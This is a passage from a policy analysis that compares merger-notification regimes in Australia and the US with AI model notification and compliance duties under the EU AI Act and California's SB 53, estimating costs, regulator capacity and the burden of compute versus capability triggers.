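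The forecast was too low only if waivers count as notifications. Companies made about 145 full notifications in the first half of 2026, a rate of about 290 a year, which is slightly below the Treasury's range. Corrs sees the waivers as a sign that the thresholds catch too many harmless deals. That is probably right, but the waivers also show that most of those deals got through by the cheaper route.

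Waivers have been quick, with a median of 13 business days according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, and the ACCC refused only 14 in six months. One refusal shows how the system can pick out deals that need closer review. Vets Central, a chain of veterinary clinics, applied for nine waivers and received eight. The ACCC refused the ninth, for a clinic near others that the company already owned, and later sent the deal to an in-depth review that also covers the chain's earlier purchases.

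The ACCC decided 92% of cases within 20 business days, having hoped for 80%. Those official times exclude the talks companies held before they could formally notify, which took the median company 12 business days and took two months or more for complicated deals. Mallesons' *Merger reform one quarter in* makes the same criticism of the headline figures. The law firm accepts that the regime is stronger and more transparent than the old one, but does not accept that it is faster or simpler.

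The regime has also caught at least one case that companies would probably not have reported before. Large supermarkets have to notify certain leases of land whatever the price, and the ACCC opposed a lease that Coles wanted in the remote mining town of Kalgoorlie because it thought a new Coles store would drive out a local competitor. Coles is challenging the decision, so it is too early to count it as a success.

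The most serious early mistake was the original law's penalty for not filing, which automatically voids any deal that should have been notified. This frightened companies whose deals were near the threshold, and some of the waiver applications may have been a precaution. The government has proposed voiding unnotified deals only if the ACCC obtains a court order. MinterEllison's *Six months in* (2026) reports that the proposed reforms also cover what counts as control of a company. The American agencies are more lenient. They received 31 late filings in 2025 and generally do not seek a penalty for a first honest mistake if the company corrects it promptly.

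### What follows an AI notification

The notification itself should be cheap for an AI developer, since in the EU it consists mainly of an estimate of training compute.

Most of the expense comes after notification. This table compares the main duties in the EU with those in California, where SB 53 has applied since January 2026.

| | EU, model with systemic risk | California, any frontier developer | California, revenue above $500 million |
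|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Summary of training data | Report on each new model | The same, plus a safety framework that it reviews every year |
| Testing | Evaluations, including attempts to make the model misbehave | None | Whatever its own framework promises |
| Incidents | Report serious ones without undue delay | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same |
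| Security | Protect the model and the hardware it runs on | None | Describe how it protects unreleased models |
| Internal use | Disputed | None | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |

National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) reports that a large developer must update its framework within 30 days of any material change and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. The highest penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

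Published estimates of what these duties cost are hard to find, so any comparison with mergers has to rely on assumptions. Suppose regulators receive 40 notifications a year, each takes as long to complete as the expanded American merger form, and the later duties cost $5 million per model, enough to pay for a team of ten to fifteen specialists and some outside testing.

| | Cases a year | Cost of forms | Cost of later duties |
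|---|---|---|---|
| American merger filings | 3,851 | $83 million | None for most deals |
| AI notifications (assumed) | 40 | $2.4 million | $200 million |

If only the cost of the forms is counted, the usual argument therefore holds: an AI regulator can tolerate more false alarms because it deals with a few dozen models from rich companies. All 40 notifications together would cost about 3% as much as a year of American merger filings. But once the duties are included, a single false alarm in AI costs over a hundred times as much as a harmless merger filing, and the total cost is larger too. Supporters of a wide trigger would do better to argue for separating the notification from the duties.

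The extra cost for the largest developers is probably well below $5 million, because they already test their models and publish safety frameworks. Even $5 million would be only 0.025% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue. It would be 1% for a company with $500 million, the California threshold, and 10% for one with $50 million.

The other main cost of merger control is delay, which hardly arises under these laws because a developer can release its model without waiting for approval. It would arise under the MONITOR Act, the Senate bill that requires approval before release. If a new model would bring in $100 million a month, a 30-day wait would cost its developer more than 1,600 times as much as a form that takes 105 hours to complete.

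### Smaller companies and open models

The EU rules have no equivalent of California's revenue tier, so a small company that trains one large model faces the same duties as Google. Crossing the threshold adds more duties for developers of open models than for others. The AI Act exempts them from much of the technical documentation that other developers have to keep, but above the threshold they lose that exemption and also take on the duties for systemic risk.

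Some of those duties are harder for companies that publish their models. A company that runs its model on its own servers can see what customers do with it and notice a serious incident. A company that publishes its model cannot see this, and it may earn nothing from most of the people who use it. It therefore has less money for these duties and has to spend more on some of them.

This is a good reason to adjust the duties, but a weaker one to exempt open models from notification. The form is no more of a burden for an open developer than for anyone else, and the regulator needs to hear about these models early because their developers cannot withdraw them once they are released.

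In March 2026, an official of the European Commission's AI Office said that some smaller developers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). Since the largest companies can most easily afford to comply, their reluctance probably has more to do with concern about trade secrets and lawsuits than with staff time.

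The record on training-data summaries supports the same conclusion. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to publish one, and it is among the cheapest duties in the Act. Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab, in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), found 39 summaries in August and judged that 20 more were missing. The only summary they found from a Chinese developer was MiniMax's. They gave most of the summaries a C for transparency and complained that developers didn't name the specific websites they had collected text from.

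Their count of 20 is open to dispute. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Sol may not need a separate summary if it is built on Luna.

### The AI Office's capacity

The AI Office can now evaluate models itself, demand documents and ask for corrective measures. According to Stan, a developer can be fined just for refusing a request for information. The office's first formal requests, in August, included additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, notes that the office also opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model.

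It has few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. A New York Times report from September, summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), put the AI safety unit at about 40 staff and found that limits on staff and budget had hampered enforcement. Eight research groups and dozens of experts have asked the Commission to have 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item.

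By a rough calculation, if a proper examination of one model took three people four months, the unit's 36 staff could examine 36 models a year and do nothing else. Kumar and Manning's central forecast implies an average of about 37 new models above 10^25 FLOP each year until the end of 2028, with more in the later years. Not every model would need a full examination, and a well-designed short notice would let the staff choose which ones to examine. But they could not both read every safety report closely and test the models that worried them.

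American merger control went through something similar in 2021, when a boom in deals more than doubled the number of notifications, from 1,637 to 3,520. Second requests rose only from 48 to 66, and the next year they fell to 47, although companies still notified 3,152 deals. At the 2020 rate of 3%, the agencies would have issued about 100 in 2021 and 90 in 2022. The boom may have brought in an unusual number of harmless investments, which would explain part of the gap. The agencies probably also had too few investigators to examine more deals.

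More notifications can reduce the attention that each one gets, and estimates of companies' paperwork don't include this effect. A wide trigger helps only if the regulator can sort the notifications it receives. Companies can make sorting easier by sending short notices in a standard form, as they do under the EU's simplified merger procedure.

### The cost of applying each trigger

A compute trigger costs less to apply than a capability trigger. A developer far below the compute threshold knows so immediately, and one near it can estimate its compute from records it already keeps. The difference in cost depends on the kind of capability test.

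Broad benchmark scores are fairly cheap to produce. Under the cost limits that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose, running their four benchmarks would take at most about $4,000 and 12 days of a skilled person's time. If that time costs $1,000 a day, the total is at most about $16,000, less than the cost of one standard American merger filing.

Tests for particular dangers need specialists. Running them can be very cheap. The median cost for the UK AI Security Institute's hardest network was $168, but the institute had to build the network first and now needs a harder one. If three specialists needed three months per model, their time would cost about $180,000.

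The next table applies these assumed costs to two groups of models that Epoch AI counted in mid-2025. The assumed cost of a compute count is $2,000, or two days' work.

| Who applies the trigger | Compute count | Four benchmarks | Danger tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 324 models above 10^23 FLOP | $0.6 million | $5.2 million | $58 million |
| Only the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP | $0.07 million | $0.5 million | $5.9 million |

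Even the largest figure is small beside what developers spend on training, so cost alone does not rule out a capability trigger. The number of specialists is the tighter limit. If each model takes nine person-months of work, 324 models would need 243 people for a year, and only a few hundred people worldwide evaluate frontier AI full-time for independent groups and public institutes.

The difference is even larger for the regulator. It can check a compute figure against chip records or a second estimate, but to check a capability result it has to judge whether the developer chose the right tests and tried hard enough. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that developers still decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody makes them disclose these decisions. She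 proposes a public list of the choices involved, so that developers would have to show which ones they had made. That would make capability results easier to compare, though the AI Office would still need people who could judge whether those choices were reasonable or just convenient for the developer.
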